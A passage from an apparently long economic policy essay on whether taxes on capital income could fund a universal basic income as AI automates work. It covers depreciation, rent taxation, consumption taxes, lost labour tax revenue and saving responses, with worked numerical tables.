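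$$\beta^{*} = \left(A \times \frac{K}{Y}\right)^{1-\sigma}\left(\frac{b}{\tau}\right)^{\sigma}.$$

At one-third capture, this gives 74% of tasks, the last row of the previous table, where output is more than six times its starting level. Getting there would take a long time because the economy also has to build more than six times as much capital. The 74% relies on the same doubtful inputs, so it is better compared with the 81% of tasks that Jones and Tonetti think machines already do than treated as a forecast.

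This version also has a limit, because an economy cannot automate more than 100% of its tasks. Nayebi's thresholds of 5.6 and 3.2 correspond to 234% and 135% of tasks, so on this reading neither can be reached. With capital worth 3.28 years of output, capital's share approaches 52% as automation approaches 100%, much as on Aghion and colleagues' path with never-ending automation. A capture rate of 14.5% would then raise at most 7.6% of output, even with no deduction for costs. Raising 11% of output would take a capture rate of at least 21%.

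Faster growth would raise that ceiling by lowering the capital-output ratio, which makes capital scarcer. The ceiling would not apply if machines could do every task, as in Korinek and Suh's fast scenarios. Unless they can, a state that keeps collecting about 15% of capital income could not fund Nayebi's basic income through automation alone. Nayebi lets saving respond to returns in an appendix, but this does not change the result because the capability parameter stays the same.

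## From capital's share to tax revenue

The funding condition so far assumes that the state can tax all capital income. A treasury gains less than this implies because owners need part of that income to replace worn-out machines, tax law exempts part of the rest, and labour tax revenue falls as income shifts from wages to capital.

### Replacing worn-out capital

Suppose capital's share is 40% of output, the capital stock is worth four years of output and 5% of it wears out each year. Replacement then costs $0.05 \times 4$, or 20% of output, which leaves 20% as net capital income. A basic income costing 11% of output would take 27.5% of gross capital income but 55% of net capital income. If $\delta$ is the depreciation rate and $\tau_{net}$ the fraction of net income that the state collects, the funding condition becomes

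$$b = \tau_{net}\left(s_K - \delta\,\frac{K}{Y}\right).$$

American figures are slightly more favorable. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of private business income at 42% in 2023, and Nayebi uses 5.6% depreciation and a capital stock worth 3.28 years of output. Replacing worn-out capital then takes 18.4% of output, or about 44% of what capital earns. That leaves net capital income of 23.6% of output, and the basic income would use up 47% of it. These results are rough, because the 42% covers only private business and the capital stock is an estimate for the whole economy.

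A capture rate therefore means little until we know which base it applies to. Bastani and colleagues show that the rate on gross income equals the rate on net income times $(1-\delta/r)$, where $\delta$ is the depreciation rate and $r$ is the yearly rental price of capital. In the American figures $r$ is 12.8%, and taking a third of gross capital income means taking 59% of net income. The 14.5% that Nayebi uses is a share of profits after depreciation, so it raises 3.4% of output. It would raise 6.1% if it applied to gross capital income.

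Faster growth raises capital's share of output more after depreciation than before it. On Aghion and colleagues' path of never-ending automation, with an elasticity of 0.5, capital's gross share was 35% when output grew by 2% a year and 45% when it grew by 4%. A faster-growing economy also has less capital to maintain for each unit of output, so net capital income rises from 21% to 34% of output. A tax of one third on net capital income raises 6.9% of output in the slower economy and 11.3% in the faster one.

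AI chips have the opposite effect because they lose value so quickly. On Luduvice and Pinheiro's figures, new chips do the same work as last year's for about 27% less, so a chip loses value even if nothing in it has worn out. If chips lose 30% of their value a year, buildings lose 3%, and investors want an 8% return on either, then every $100 invested has to earn $38 a year in chips but $11 in buildings. In both cases, only $8 of that is net income.

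At those rates, the $625 billion of AI capital in the United States in 2024 would have earned about 0.8% of GDP gross and under 0.2% net. If the stock were ten times as large and GDP the same, it would earn 8.2% of GDP but add only 1.7% of GDP to the net base, because replacing the chips would cost 6.5% of GDP a year, nearly a third of all American investment. An economy that saves a fixed 22% of output could not replace the chips and also maintain its existing buildings and machines, so the stock of other capital would shrink.

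### Normal returns, rents and immediate write-offs

Net capital income still includes both the normal return, which is just high enough to make an investment worthwhile given its risk, and economic rent, which comes from things like market power or scarce land. A tax on the normal return discourages investment, but a tax on rent does not, because the owner would have invested for less. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) base their advice in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* on this distinction.

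How much of American capital income is rent depends on the return investors require, which nobody observes. If they require 5% a year after depreciation, the normal return on capital worth 3.28 years of output is 16.4% of output, which leaves 7.2% as rent. If they require 7%, rent is only 0.6%. In either case, a 100% tax on rent would not pay for a basic income of 11% of output. Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on rents from fixed resources to raise only limited revenue in today's economy, and they warn that a high return on a risky investment may be a reward for bearing the risk.

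A tax that lets firms deduct the whole cost of an investment at once automatically separates rent from the normal return. Suppose a firm spends $1,000 on a machine that lasts a year, and the tax rate is 21%. The deduction saves the firm $210 immediately. If the machine brings in $1,080, the 8% return that investors require, the firm pays $226.80 in tax a year later. At 8% interest, that is worth $210 today, so the state gains nothing. If the machine brings in $1,300, the tax is $273, worth $253 today, and the state gains $43, which is 21% of the rent in present value. An ordinary profit tax, which allows the deduction only as the machine wears out, would collect $16.80 even if the machine earned only the normal return.

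Since July 2025, American law has permanently allowed firms to write off most equipment, including servers and chips, in the year they buy it. Firms can also still deduct interest, within limits. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a tax on rent alone would have no interest deduction. If our firm borrowed the $1,000 at 8%, it would deduct another $80, saving $16.80 in tax, and the state would lose money on a machine that earns the normal return. Firms that make losses, by contrast, have no profits to deduct a write-off from, so they must wait to use it unless the state pays refunds. Korinek and Lockwood call this symmetric treatment of gains and losses difficult to implement.

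If write-offs applied to all investment, the tax base in any one year would be gross capital income minus investment. With capital's share at 42% of output and investment at 22%, the base would be 20% of output, a little less than net capital income. Most of the revenue would repay the state for write-offs it granted in earlier years, plus the normal return. If a rush to build data centres raised investment to 30% of output before the profits arrived, the base would shrink to 12%, and a one-third tax would raise 4% of output instead of 6.7%.

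### The case for taxing consumption

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages, and in the first they would rely mainly on a consumption tax rather than a tax on capital income. In this stage, machines do nearly all the work but people still consume most of what the economy makes. The most that a state can collect from wages approaches zero as a share of output. Taxes on rent play a growing part, and a tax on the normal return to capital is a fallback for when evasion or untaxed home production limits what the consumption tax can raise.

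Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxing consumption because a constant consumption tax does not reduce the reward for saving. A 25% sales tax takes a fifth of whatever people spend. Someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods today, or invest it at 8% and buy $86.40 worth next year, which is 8% more. A 20% tax on capital income would cut that reward to 6.4%. The consumption tax also reaches existing wealth, since its owners pay when they spend it. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, it is equivalent to taxing wages and the initial stock of capital.

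American households spend about two thirds of GDP, so a 16.5% tax on that spending would raise 11% of GDP. If shops passed the tax on in full, a $12,000 payment would buy only about $10,300 of goods. Protecting its purchasing power would take a tax of nearly 20%. Anyone spending less than the average of about $73,000 per adult would still gain. The government could raise this revenue without waiting for capital's share to rise.

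Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to taxes on AI itself. A tax on the tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) that households buy for their own use is a consumption tax, but a tax on the tokens, robots or computing power that firms use in production raises the cost of production. They would not tax business use of any of these until their second stage, in which autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption. By then the consumption tax fails too. In a simple version of that stage, they find that the best yearly tax rate on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. On a capital stock of 3.28 years of output, that would raise 13% of output.

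According to the editor's note on Brookings' *Future tax policy* (2026), a short version of the argument, Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and Anthropic had no input into the piece. Its advice differs from Amodei's in any case, since neither of his two taxes falls on consumption.

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) agrees that consumption taxes will probably grow but doubts that this would be much of a change. Most rich countries already have them, and American tax breaks for saving make the income tax work rather like a consumption tax for most households. His main disagreement with Korinek and Lockwood is about taxing capital. Theorists mostly advise against taxing the normal return to capital, but governments everywhere tax dividends, interest, capital gains and profits. Weinzierl suggests that they do so because people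 accept an economic system more readily when its winners pay, and that this acceptance may be worth more than the investment lost. The argument would become stronger as AI made owners richer, but it leaves open how much investment the tax would discourage.

Weinzierl also doubts that a basic income is the best use of the money. He would rather subsidise work, including meaningful work that is badly paid today, because he thinks losing a career does harm that cash payments cannot repair.

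### The labour taxes that automation removes

Automation moves income from workers to owners, and governments already tax the workers. If the state collects a fraction $\tau_L$ of labour income and $\tau_K$ of capital income, its revenue from the two, as a share of output, is $\tau_L(1-s_K) + \tau_K s_K$. When capital's share rises, revenue changes by

$$(\tau_K - \tau_L)\times \Delta s_K.$$

Bastani and colleagues put the European Union's tax rate on labour at 37% and its rate on gross capital income at 19.6%. At these rates, each percentage point of output that shifts from labour to capital reduces tax revenue by about 0.17% of output.

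This changes the basic income calculation more than any other step does. The next table uses the European tax rates and starts from Europe's capital share of 48%, at which the two taxes raise 28.6% of output. It assumes that the state still needs that revenue for its current spending and that a basic income costs another 11% of output.

| Capital's share | Revenue from labour at 37% | Capture rate that replaces lost revenue | Capture rate that also pays for the basic income |
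|---|---|---|---|
| 48% (now) | 19% | 20% | 42% |
| 60% | 15% | 23% | 41% |
| 80% | 7% | 27% | 40% |
| 100% | 0% | 29% | 40% |

The capture rate needed for the basic income hardly changes as capital's share rises. A larger share brings in more capital tax, but nearly all of the gain replaces taxes that workers used to pay. Under the condition $s_K = b/\tau$, a one-third capture rate was enough once capital earned a third of output. In this table, one third is never enough, even if capital earns everything, because the state has to raise 39.6% of output in tax. The table's rates also apply to gross capital income, before depreciation. If European capital wears out as fast as American capital, 42% of gross capital income is about two thirds of net income.

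To leave money for a basic income, existing spending would have to grow more slowly than output. Bastani and colleagues studied this possibility with a model that divides the economy into a market sector and tax-funded services such as health care and education. Wages make up 46% of value added in the market sector and 78% in public services. They assumed that replacing a worker with a machine initially cuts the cost of a task by 20%, then compared the economy before and after more tasks were automated. The scenarios illustrate the effects of a given amount of automation and are not forecasts.

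In their main scenario, which raises output by 12%, wages rise by 2.8% and capital income by 23%, so revenue grows by about 9.5%, less than output. The deficit widens by 0.87 points of value added. The formula above accounts for 0.79 of that, which is the fall in labour's share (about 4.5 points) multiplied by the gap between the tax rates (17.4 points). Rising wages also make nurses and teachers more expensive, but this adds less than a tenth of a point. The gap in tax rates also explains most of the differences between countries. The gap is 29 points in Slovakia, where the deficit widens by 1.43 points, and about 7 points in Luxembourg, where the deficit widens by 0.41.

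Surprisingly, automating public services faster does not help. It makes them cheaper, but it also moves more income from labour to capital, and this shift outweighs the savings when services grow with demand.

If the government freezes services in real terms, the deficit falls by 1.54 points instead, because spending on services shrinks by about two points as a share of value added. Private consumption grows by 17%, while services such as schools and hospitals don't grow at all. Between the two extremes, services could grow by 7.3% without widening the deficit, compared with the 11.3% that people would want. If existing cash benefits rose only with prices, their cost would fall by a similar amount, about 2.0 points of value added. That would cover less than a fifth of a basic income, and pensioners would fall behind everybody else.

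How far to trust these numbers depends on two assumptions. The first is that firms can rent any amount of capital at a fixed price. When Bastani and colleagues fixed the capital stock instead, wages fell by 9 to 10% and the deficit widened by only 0.47 points. The second is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so more automation always lowers labour's share. At lower elasticities automation may not lower it, although they checked that it still does at European values.

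American studies have reached similar conclusions. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) considered a scenario in which AI adds half a percentage point to annual business productivity growth and raises all incomes proportionally. After 30 years, federal debt would be 39 percentage points of GDP lower than otherwise. Only 2 of those points would come from higher revenue relative to GDP, while 30 would come from spending growing more slowly than GDP. They doubt that voters would see this slower spending growth as a continuation of current policy, since retirees, for instance, would fall behind workers. In a harsher scenario, AI adds a full point to productivity growth, employment falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of households.

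Iselin and Nunn (2026) project in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030, about 7% of the $3.2 trillion a year that a $12,000 basic income would cost.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, objects that displaced workers will mostly find new jobs, and that governments should not redesign taxes around a fall in labour income. It asks how far labour's share would have to drop before tax revenue fell in absolute terms. With the European rates and the growth in Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, the answer is about 18 points, from 52% of output to 34%. ITIF is therefore right that growth would probably raise revenue, which is reassuring for a government that only has to meet a fixed bill, but not for one that wants to add 11% of GDP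 to its spending.

### Where the American gap comes from

At the top federal rates, the United States taxes profits about as heavily as high salaries. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) lists these rates as 37% on labour income, 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains. A company that earns $100 pays $21, and a rich shareholder who receives the other $79 pays 23.8% of it, or $18.80, which brings the total to 39.8%. But shareholders who do not sell pay no capital gains tax, and retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which own much of the capital, pay little or nothing. Together with the write-offs, this explains why the state collects so much less than 39.8%.

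This also limits what one of Amodei's proposals, a higher capital gains tax, can do. View from the Peak's *How the US Tax Code Subsidizes Artificial Cognition*, a personal newsletter post, quotes a Tax Policy Center estimate that long-term capital gains and qualified dividends brought in about $271 billion of income tax in 2025. The higher tax would have to raise twelve times as much to fund the basic income alone. Even doubling the revenue would add less than 1% of GDP.

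### Who ends up with the gains

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have studied how federal revenue changes when AI replaces workers outright. Their four scenarios vary whether the displaced workers find new jobs and whether companies sell AI at monopoly prices or at cost. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) simulated both the loss of all human work and a transition in which AI displaces 10% of workers. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Price, Martineau and Wenger, 2026) applied the framework again in November and cited an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15% of American working hours over 15 years, with lawyers, analysts and software developers among the hardest hit.

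Those people pay most of the income tax. Price and Suresh attribute 84% of federal revenue in 2024 to individual income and payroll taxes. Price, Martineau and Wenger put the share from labour at two thirds, and the difference is probably individual income tax on investments. Price and Suresh expect a shock to revenue the size of a recession even if all the displaced workers find jobs at similar pay.

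If displaced workers do not find new jobs, the price of AI matters most. A monopolist selling AI that replaces an analyst on $100,000 a year can charge nearly that much, so most of the old salary becomes profit. Price and Suresh find that the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to match what the state collects on wages. That implies that, at the current rate, the state would lose around $21,000 a year in tax revenue on this job.

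Competition could push the price down to the cost of running the AI, say $10,000. Employers would then pass the other $90,000 on to customers, leaving almost no profit to tax but giving customers $90,000 more to spend. If they spend it, it becomes someone's income, which the state taxes. If they don't, total spending falls, and revenue falls with it even though the economy produces as much as before. Price and Suresh therefore advise governments to stabilise spending if AI causes prices to drop. They also say that a universal income would need its own robust source of funds. A corporate tax raises the most revenue in the monopoly case and little in the competitive one, while a consumption tax would collect something in both.

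Much of the profit may belong to foreigners. The Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* warns that governments can lose the right to tax AI profits altogether when the companies are headquartered abroad. If a European firm replaces workers costing €600,000 with an AI service costing €480,000, the government loses €222,000 of labour tax at the average European rate. Capital taxes on the fee and on the firm's savings recover about €118,000 if the seller is domestic, but only about €24,000 if the fee goes abroad untaxed. The government loses less if the workers find other jobs and keep paying tax.

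Bastani and colleagues calculated this for the whole EU, assuming that foreign investors finance all the capital that automation adds. Foreigners then own about a fifth of the capital stock. If countries tax capital income where the owner lives, the deficit widens by 2.9 points of value added. Freezing public services no longer prevents this, because the income paid to foreigners isn't subject to the consumption tax either. If countries tax capital income where the capital is used, the deficit widens by 0.8 points, or 0.2 with frozen services.

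The choice between taxing at home and taxing abroad makes a difference of two points of GDP in this example, far more than the gap in the original scenario. Collecting the tax where firms use the capital is harder for an AI model than for a factory, because a multinational can assign the model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and charge its other branches for using it. Price and Suresh want to stop American companies from moving intellectual property abroad in this way. Bastani and colleagues note that profit shifting already inflates Ireland's measured output.

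*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* treats AI as an imported input. In its model, some workers lose wages when cheap AI arrives, and a supplier with market power can then hurt them again by raising its price. Monopoly profits make a basic income easier to fund in Nayebi's formula, but for a country without its own AI companies, those profits would go to another country's treasury or shareholders.

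### Owning capital instead of taxing it

The state can also collect capital income by owning capital. Korinek and Lockwood recommend preparing early by having a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) hold shares in AI companies. They also suggest windfall clauses, in which companies volunteer to share exceptional profits, and giving every citizen some capital directly. A fund earns more when capital earns more, so it insures the public against automation without a forecast. It also does not reduce the return that private investors keep.

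At the American figures above, capital earns 7.2% a year after depreciation, so the fund would need to own 47% of the country's capital to pay out 11% of GDP. That is worth about 1.5 years of GDP, or $44 trillion. To keep pace with an economy growing at 1.1% a year, the fund would also have to reinvest part of its income, so it would need to own 55% of the capital, or about $52 trillion.

A state must raise the money to buy these shares. Dynan and colleagues quote an official projection that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in three decades. Borrowing to buy the smaller fund would immediately add about 150 percentage points, and the fund would gain only the difference between the shares' returns and the interest on the debt. Much of that difference compensates for risk, so a bad decade for shares would leave the state with the debt and a fund that had lost value.

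Buying shares does not capture much rent either. If investors expect an AI company to make huge profits, its share price already includes them, so the fund pays for the rent when it buys. It earns more than a normal return only if AI does better than the market expected. This is an argument for buying early, but doing so is a gamble that the market is underestimating AI.

Instead of buying shares, the state could require companies to issue them to the public for free. A 20% stake obtained this way is close to a 20% tax on everything the company distributes, including returns on past investments. It discourages new investment as a profit tax does, unless the state also pays 20% of the cost. The stake then works like the tax with immediate write-offs, and the state again earns only a share of the rent plus a normal return on its own money.

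Public funds have an advantage over any domestic tax because they can own foreign shares. A country that imports all its AI could collect part of the profits as dividends, after the AI companies had paid tax in their own countries. Its fund would do better to hold shares in the whole world economy than in AI companies alone, since AI could become too cheap to earn anything, as in Jones and Tonetti's exercise.

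## What the fixed saving rate hides

Most of the funding arithmetic so far uses a fixed saving rate, which sets the long-run capital-output ratio at $s/(g_Y+\delta)$ regardless of the tax. Nayebi plots capture rates up to 100%, where private owners keep nothing while investment stays at 22% of output, which makes sense only if the state does the investing.

The main objection to a capital-income tax is that people will build up less capital if they keep less of what it earns. A model with a fixed saving rate cannot test this objection, because it assumes that the tax does not change the share of income people save.

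### A 50% tax under two saving rules

The usual alternative is to suppose that households have a target return. They add to their wealth as long as the return after tax is above the target, and run it down when the return is below. More capital earns less per unit, so saving pushes the return down until it meets the target. In the long run the rental price of capital has to cover depreciation, the target return $\rho$ and the tax. If $t$ is the tax rate on net capital income,

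$$r = \delta + \frac{\rho}{1-t}.$$

The same formula holds in a small open economy whose investors can earn $\rho$ abroad. Bastani and colleagues assume such an economy, but they leave tax rates unchanged, so their deficits don't include any effect a new tax would have on the capital stock.

Suppose capital's share is 40%, capital is worth four years of output, 5% of it wears out each year and the target return is 5%. The rental price is then $0.40/4$, or 10%. With a 50% tax on net income, capital must earn 10% after depreciation for its owners to keep 5%, so the rental price rises to 15%.

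If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and the automated share and machine productivity stay constant, the price formula makes capital's share proportional to the square root of the rental price. A 50% rise in the rental price therefore raises capital's share from 40% to $0.40 \times \sqrt{1.5}$, or 49%. Labour's share falls from 60% to 51%. Because labour's share is proportional to the square root of the wage, the wage falls to $(0.51/0.60)^2$, or 72% of its old level. Output is total wages divided by labour's share, so it falls to 85% of its old level, which the table sets at 100.

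| | No tax | 50% tax, fixed saving rate | 50% tax, fixed target return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental price of capital | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Net return that owners keep | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Capital-output ratio | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Capital's share | 40% | 40% | 49% |
| Output | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 43.4 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 10 | 13.9 |
| Wages plus revenue | 60 | 70 | 57.2 |

Under the fixed saving rate, the tax raises 10% of output and owners pay all of it. Wages and output don't change. Under the target return, the tax raises more, 13.9% of the old output, but workers lose 16.6% in wages. Even if the state gave them all the revenue, they would be worse off than before the tax.

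Owners keep a 5% return with or without the tax, so the whole five-point rise in the rental price goes to the state. The state collects it on the remaining capital, which is worth 2.8 years of the old output. Workers pay that higher price and also lose what the missing capital used to add to their wages. In the long run, the tax on owners' income therefore acts as a tax on wages, and workers lose more than the state collects. Owners lose too, because they earn the old return on 31% less capital, although they spent part of the difference while running it down.

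Capital's share rises in this economy because capital has become scarce. When tasks are hard to replace with one another, firms can't shift much work away from the automated ones, so they pay 50% more per unit for 31% less capital. Capital's total income rises about 4% while output falls 15%. Automation also raises capital's share, but output normally grows with it, so a treasury that watched only the share could mistake a shortage of capital for economic progress.

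The simple funding condition has the same flaw. After the rental price has adjusted, a 50% tax on net capital income takes exactly one third of gross capital income, the capture rate used throughout. Gross capital income is 49% of output, so the tax raises 16% of output, more than the 11% a basic income costs. The tax therefore meets the condition, although wages have fallen by 28%. The treasury would also lose some of the tax it collects on wages. At the European rate of 37%, the loss would be 6.2% of the old output, nearly half of what the new tax raises.

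How bad the trade is depends on the elasticity. The next table applies the same 50% tax and the same target return.

| Elasticity between tasks | Capital's share after the tax | Change in output | Change in wages | Revenue, % of old output | Lost wages, % of old output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 53% | −10% | −30% | 15.9% | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 49% | −15% | −28% | 13.9% | 16.6% |
| 1 | 40% | −24% | −24% | 10.2% | 14.2% |
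| 2 | 27% | −33% | −18% | 6.0% | 10.9% |

Capital is a better tax base when the elasticity between tasks is low, because firms need it and keep most of it when it is taxed. The revenue then replaces nearly 90% of the lost wages, compared with just over half at an elasticity of two. In practice, firms would probably return some automated tasks to people if machines became more expensive, as Zeira's adoption rule implies. The economy would then behave as if the elasticity between tasks were higher than it is.

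### The saving decision in Nayebi's appendix

In Nayebi's appendix, households choose how much to consume and save, and in the long run they hold capital until

$$f'(K) = \frac{1}{\beta_h} - (1-\delta),$$

where $f'(K)$ is what one more unit of capital adds to output and $\beta_h$ is the weight households give to next year's welfare relative to this year's. Nayebi concludes that lower saving always makes the transfer easier to fund, since less capital means a larger capital share.

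The left side of that condition should be what owners receive, which is $(1-\tau)f'(K)$ when the state captures a fraction $\tau$ of capital income. Without the $(1-\tau)$, the households in the appendix save as if they were untaxed, even at a capture rate of 100%. The appendix therefore covers the effect of impatience but not of the tax. Its conclusion about capital's share of output is correct, as the 50% example confirms, but it leaves out the fall in output and wages. In the main text, Nayebi warns that a levy may deter investment and that the formula cannot identify the best tax rate.

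### The case for a zero tax, and the challenge to it

In the mid-1980s Kenneth Judd and Christophe Chamley separately concluded that governments should not tax capital in the long run. Judd's model has capitalists, who live off their wealth, and workers, who spend everything they earn. The government taxes capital to fund payments to workers. Surprisingly, Judd found that the tax should end up at zero even if the government cares only about the workers.

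In the example, long-run wage losses exceed the revenue at any tax rate. The gap is small for low taxes but grows quickly. At a 25% tax, revenue is 5.8% of what output was before the tax, and lost wages are 6.2%. At a 75% tax, they are 23% and 37%.

Another argument against taxing capital income is that the burden grows the longer people save. Suppose capital earns 10% before tax and 5% after. Someone who saves $100 for a year has $105 instead of $110, which is like a 4.5% tax on next year's spending. Over thirty years, the same $100 grows to $432 instead of $1,745, which is like a 75% tax. A constant tax on capital income therefore works like a consumption tax that rises forever, which looks like a poor way to raise money.

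The conclusion about the long run does not follow from the models. Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, reexamined Judd's main model and found that the best long-run tax depends on the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily owners shift their spending from one year to another when the return changes. If this elasticity is below one, the best tax for workers rises over time and settles at a high level. The tax on wealth then goes to 100% if the government has no other spending to finance.

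If capital owners have an elasticity of intertemporal substitution below one, they respond to an announced future tax by saving more now, because they expect to be poorer. The extra capital raises wages and revenue for a long time before the tax takes effect. A government that cares about workers would therefore promise low taxes now and higher ones later. If the elasticity is above one, the optimal tax eventually falls to zero, but it may take centuries to drop below 1% of wealth.

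Chamley's model has a single kind of household and a cap on the capital tax rate. Straub and Werning show that the cap in this model can bind forever if the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is below one and public debt is high enough, even though the state could balance its budget with a lower capital tax. A common argument against taxing capital indefinitely is that it amounts to taxing consumption at an ever-rising rate, but they don't accept this as a firm reason.

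Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, argues that both the zero rate and the very high rate result from an oddity in how mathematicians treat infinity, and that neither matters much for real tax policy. That seems right for a basic income, whose finances a government has to plan over decades. The dispute also doesn't apply to economic rent, which a state can tax without reducing saving.

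### The years before capital shrinks

On the day the 50% tax starts, all the factories and servers are still there, wages have not changed, and the state collects 10% of output. A fixed saving rate gives exactly this outcome, which describes the first years reasonably well but the long run poorly.

How long workers gain from the tax depends on how quickly owners run down their wealth. If owners spend 5% of it each year regardless of what it earns, half of the eventual fall in capital takes about nine years. Workers who receive all the revenue are better off than before for about 21 years, and after that they are slightly worse off for good. Workers who discount the future at 5% a year would vote for the tax.

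Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2024), in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, study such a vote in a task model. Their workers own no capital and spend all their income, while a minority, the entrepreneurs, own all of it and spend a fixed fraction of their wealth. Workers are the majority, so they set the taxes. In the long run they tax capital at a higher rate than labour and pay the difference to themselves as a partial basic income.

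During a burst of automation, however, the same workers prefer to lower the capital tax and accept smaller payments. Automation makes capital more valuable, and workers want entrepreneurs to build it faster because more capital raises wages. Compared with keeping taxes as they were, this policy is worth 0.7% of consumption to workers and 21.6% to entrepreneurs, whose welfare the voters ignore. Workers gain little because the smaller payments now nearly offset the higher wages later, while entrepreneurs gain throughout.

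These results are awkward for plans to raise capital taxes just as AI spreads, because they imply that a basic income funded from capital would shrink during the transition, when displaced workers might need it most. But in the model, all workers are alike and can move freely between tasks. A worker who had lost a career to automation might well vote differently from the average.

### How much capital owners would withdraw

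The two saving rules are extreme cases. Under one, the amount of capital doesn't depend on the after-tax return at all, and under the other, owners respond to any return below the target by cutting their wealth until the return recovers. There is little direct evidence on where actual saving behavior falls between them.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) draws on two studies for the effects of wealth taxes. Results from Marius Brülhart and co-authors imply that declared wealth falls by 0.7 to 0.8% when a tax lowers the fraction of wealth that owners keep by 1%. Katrine Jakobsen and co-authors find that each percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of top wealth-holders by about 2% through migration. In the 50% example, the state takes 5% of wealth each year. By these figures, declared wealth would fall by about 4% and about a tenth of the richest owners would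 leave, whereas the capital stock falls by 31% under the target return.

These responses may be too small, though, and they include more than changes in saving. Brülhart and co-authors found that cutting the wealth tax by one percentage point in Swiss cantons raised declared wealth by at least 43% within six years. They attributed little of this to saving and much more to people moving, house prices and evasion. Hidden wealth can still finance factories and support wages, so hiding it reduces tax revenue without shrinking the economy. A tax of 5% of wealth a year is also well outside the range that either study could observe.

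Theory gives some reason to expect an intermediate case. In *Uneven Growth* (2022), Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo argue that automation raises the demand for capital, but owners supply more only if they earn a higher return. Part of the gain from automation therefore goes to people who already have wealth, and wages can stagnate. If owners instead had a fixed target return, they would save until the return fell back to it, and workers would get the gain. So if automation is making wealth more profitable in the long run, owners' supply of capital must be limited, and they would bear part of a tax on it.

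If owners hold about half a percent less capital for each 1% fall in the return they keep, the 50% tax raises 12.1% of the old output and lowers wages by 7.9% of the old output. Total output falls by 7%. If workers received the revenue, they would gain 4.2% of the old output, compared with a gain of 10% under the fixed saving rate and a loss of 2.8% under the fixed target. The tax could pay for a basic income of 11% of the old output, and owners would bear a large part of the cost.

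### Paying people who save less

A fixed saving rate also assumes that the economy saves the same fraction of output whether the income goes to a shareholder or to someone receiving a basic income. But richer households save a larger share of their income, so moving income from owners to everyone else should lower total saving even if nobody's saving habits change.

The economist Luigi Pasinetti solved the extreme version exactly in 1962. Suppose only owners save, and they always save 40% of their net income after tax. Their capital then grows at 40% of the return they keep. In the long run it must grow as fast as the economy, so if the economy grows by 2% a year, the after-tax return has to be $0.02/0.40$, or 5%, at any tax rate. This equals the target return in the example, although no one here has a target. Owners follow a fixed rule, as in Nayebi's model, but a tax on their income still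 shrinks the capital stock because the people who receive the money spend it.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar 2026) models a less extreme economy in which households differ in skill and wealth and save partly to protect against losing income. Poor, low-skilled households spend about 28 cents of an extra dollar right away, and rich, high-skilled ones about 14. Paying out the revenue from an automation tax in equal amounts leaves the economy with 6% less capital than paying it out in proportion to income. That is a modest loss for much better targeting. The calibration is a deliberate stress test, with very impatient households and strong displacement of low-skilled workers, so the 6% is illustrative.

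Bayraktar's tax falls on the amount of automation, so firms can avoid it by automating less. Doubling the tax rate raises revenue by only 44%. At about six times the original rate, firms stop automating and the tax raises nothing.

A basic income may also reduce saving because people save partly to protect themselves against bad years, and a guaranteed payment makes that less necessary. Atolia and colleagues review studies that simulate this motive and report that every study finds less capital under a basic income, though people end up better off in some and worse off in others. This reduction in saving comes from the payment, so it would occur whatever tax financed it.

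### Simulated basic incomes

Benzell and Ye (2024), in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, combine several of these effects in a model of the world economy. The model has 17 regions, people who save over their lifetimes, and firms that choose when to adopt new technology and can move their capital abroad. In the main scenario, automation proceeds ten times as fast as it would otherwise, and capital's share of US income rises from about 34% to 60% by 2060. US output in 2050 is more than 70% higher than it would be without the acceleration.

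In this model, people expect to be richer, so they save less just when firms want to invest much more. Interest rates rise, and until the middle of the century the world accumulates capital more slowly than it would have without AI. A fixed saving rate also misses this effect, which has nothing to do with taxes.

Benzell and Ye then give Americans $5,000 a year on top of existing benefits, less than half of the 11% yardstick. They finance it in four ways.

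| Source of the money | Effect on US output by 2050 | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rates on all personal taxes | about 2–3% lower | the lowest-earning 76% |
| Higher income tax on top earners | about 2–3% lower | the lowest-earning 76%, by most |
| Value-added tax | about 2–3% lower | the lowest-earning 76% |
| Corporate tax, raised by the US alone | no figure given | nobody |

The corporate tax fails because the businesses that use AI most are also the most mobile. When they leave, the tax base shrinks, and even the people who receive the basic income end up worse off. Corporate profits are also a small base compared with wages or consumption, so the tax rate would have to be very high.

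Much of this result depends on one country raising the tax alone. If all large economies raised it together, capital would have nowhere to go, and the remaining loss would come from lower saving and take longer to appear. Benzell and Ye don't simulate a coordinated tax, but they do test a savings scheme that helps young workers on low and middle incomes build up their own capital. The scheme lowers output by only 0.5% by 2050 but by 5% by 2100. They attribute this loss to the economic waste from its taxes and transfers.

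### Capital taxes when AI does only some of the work

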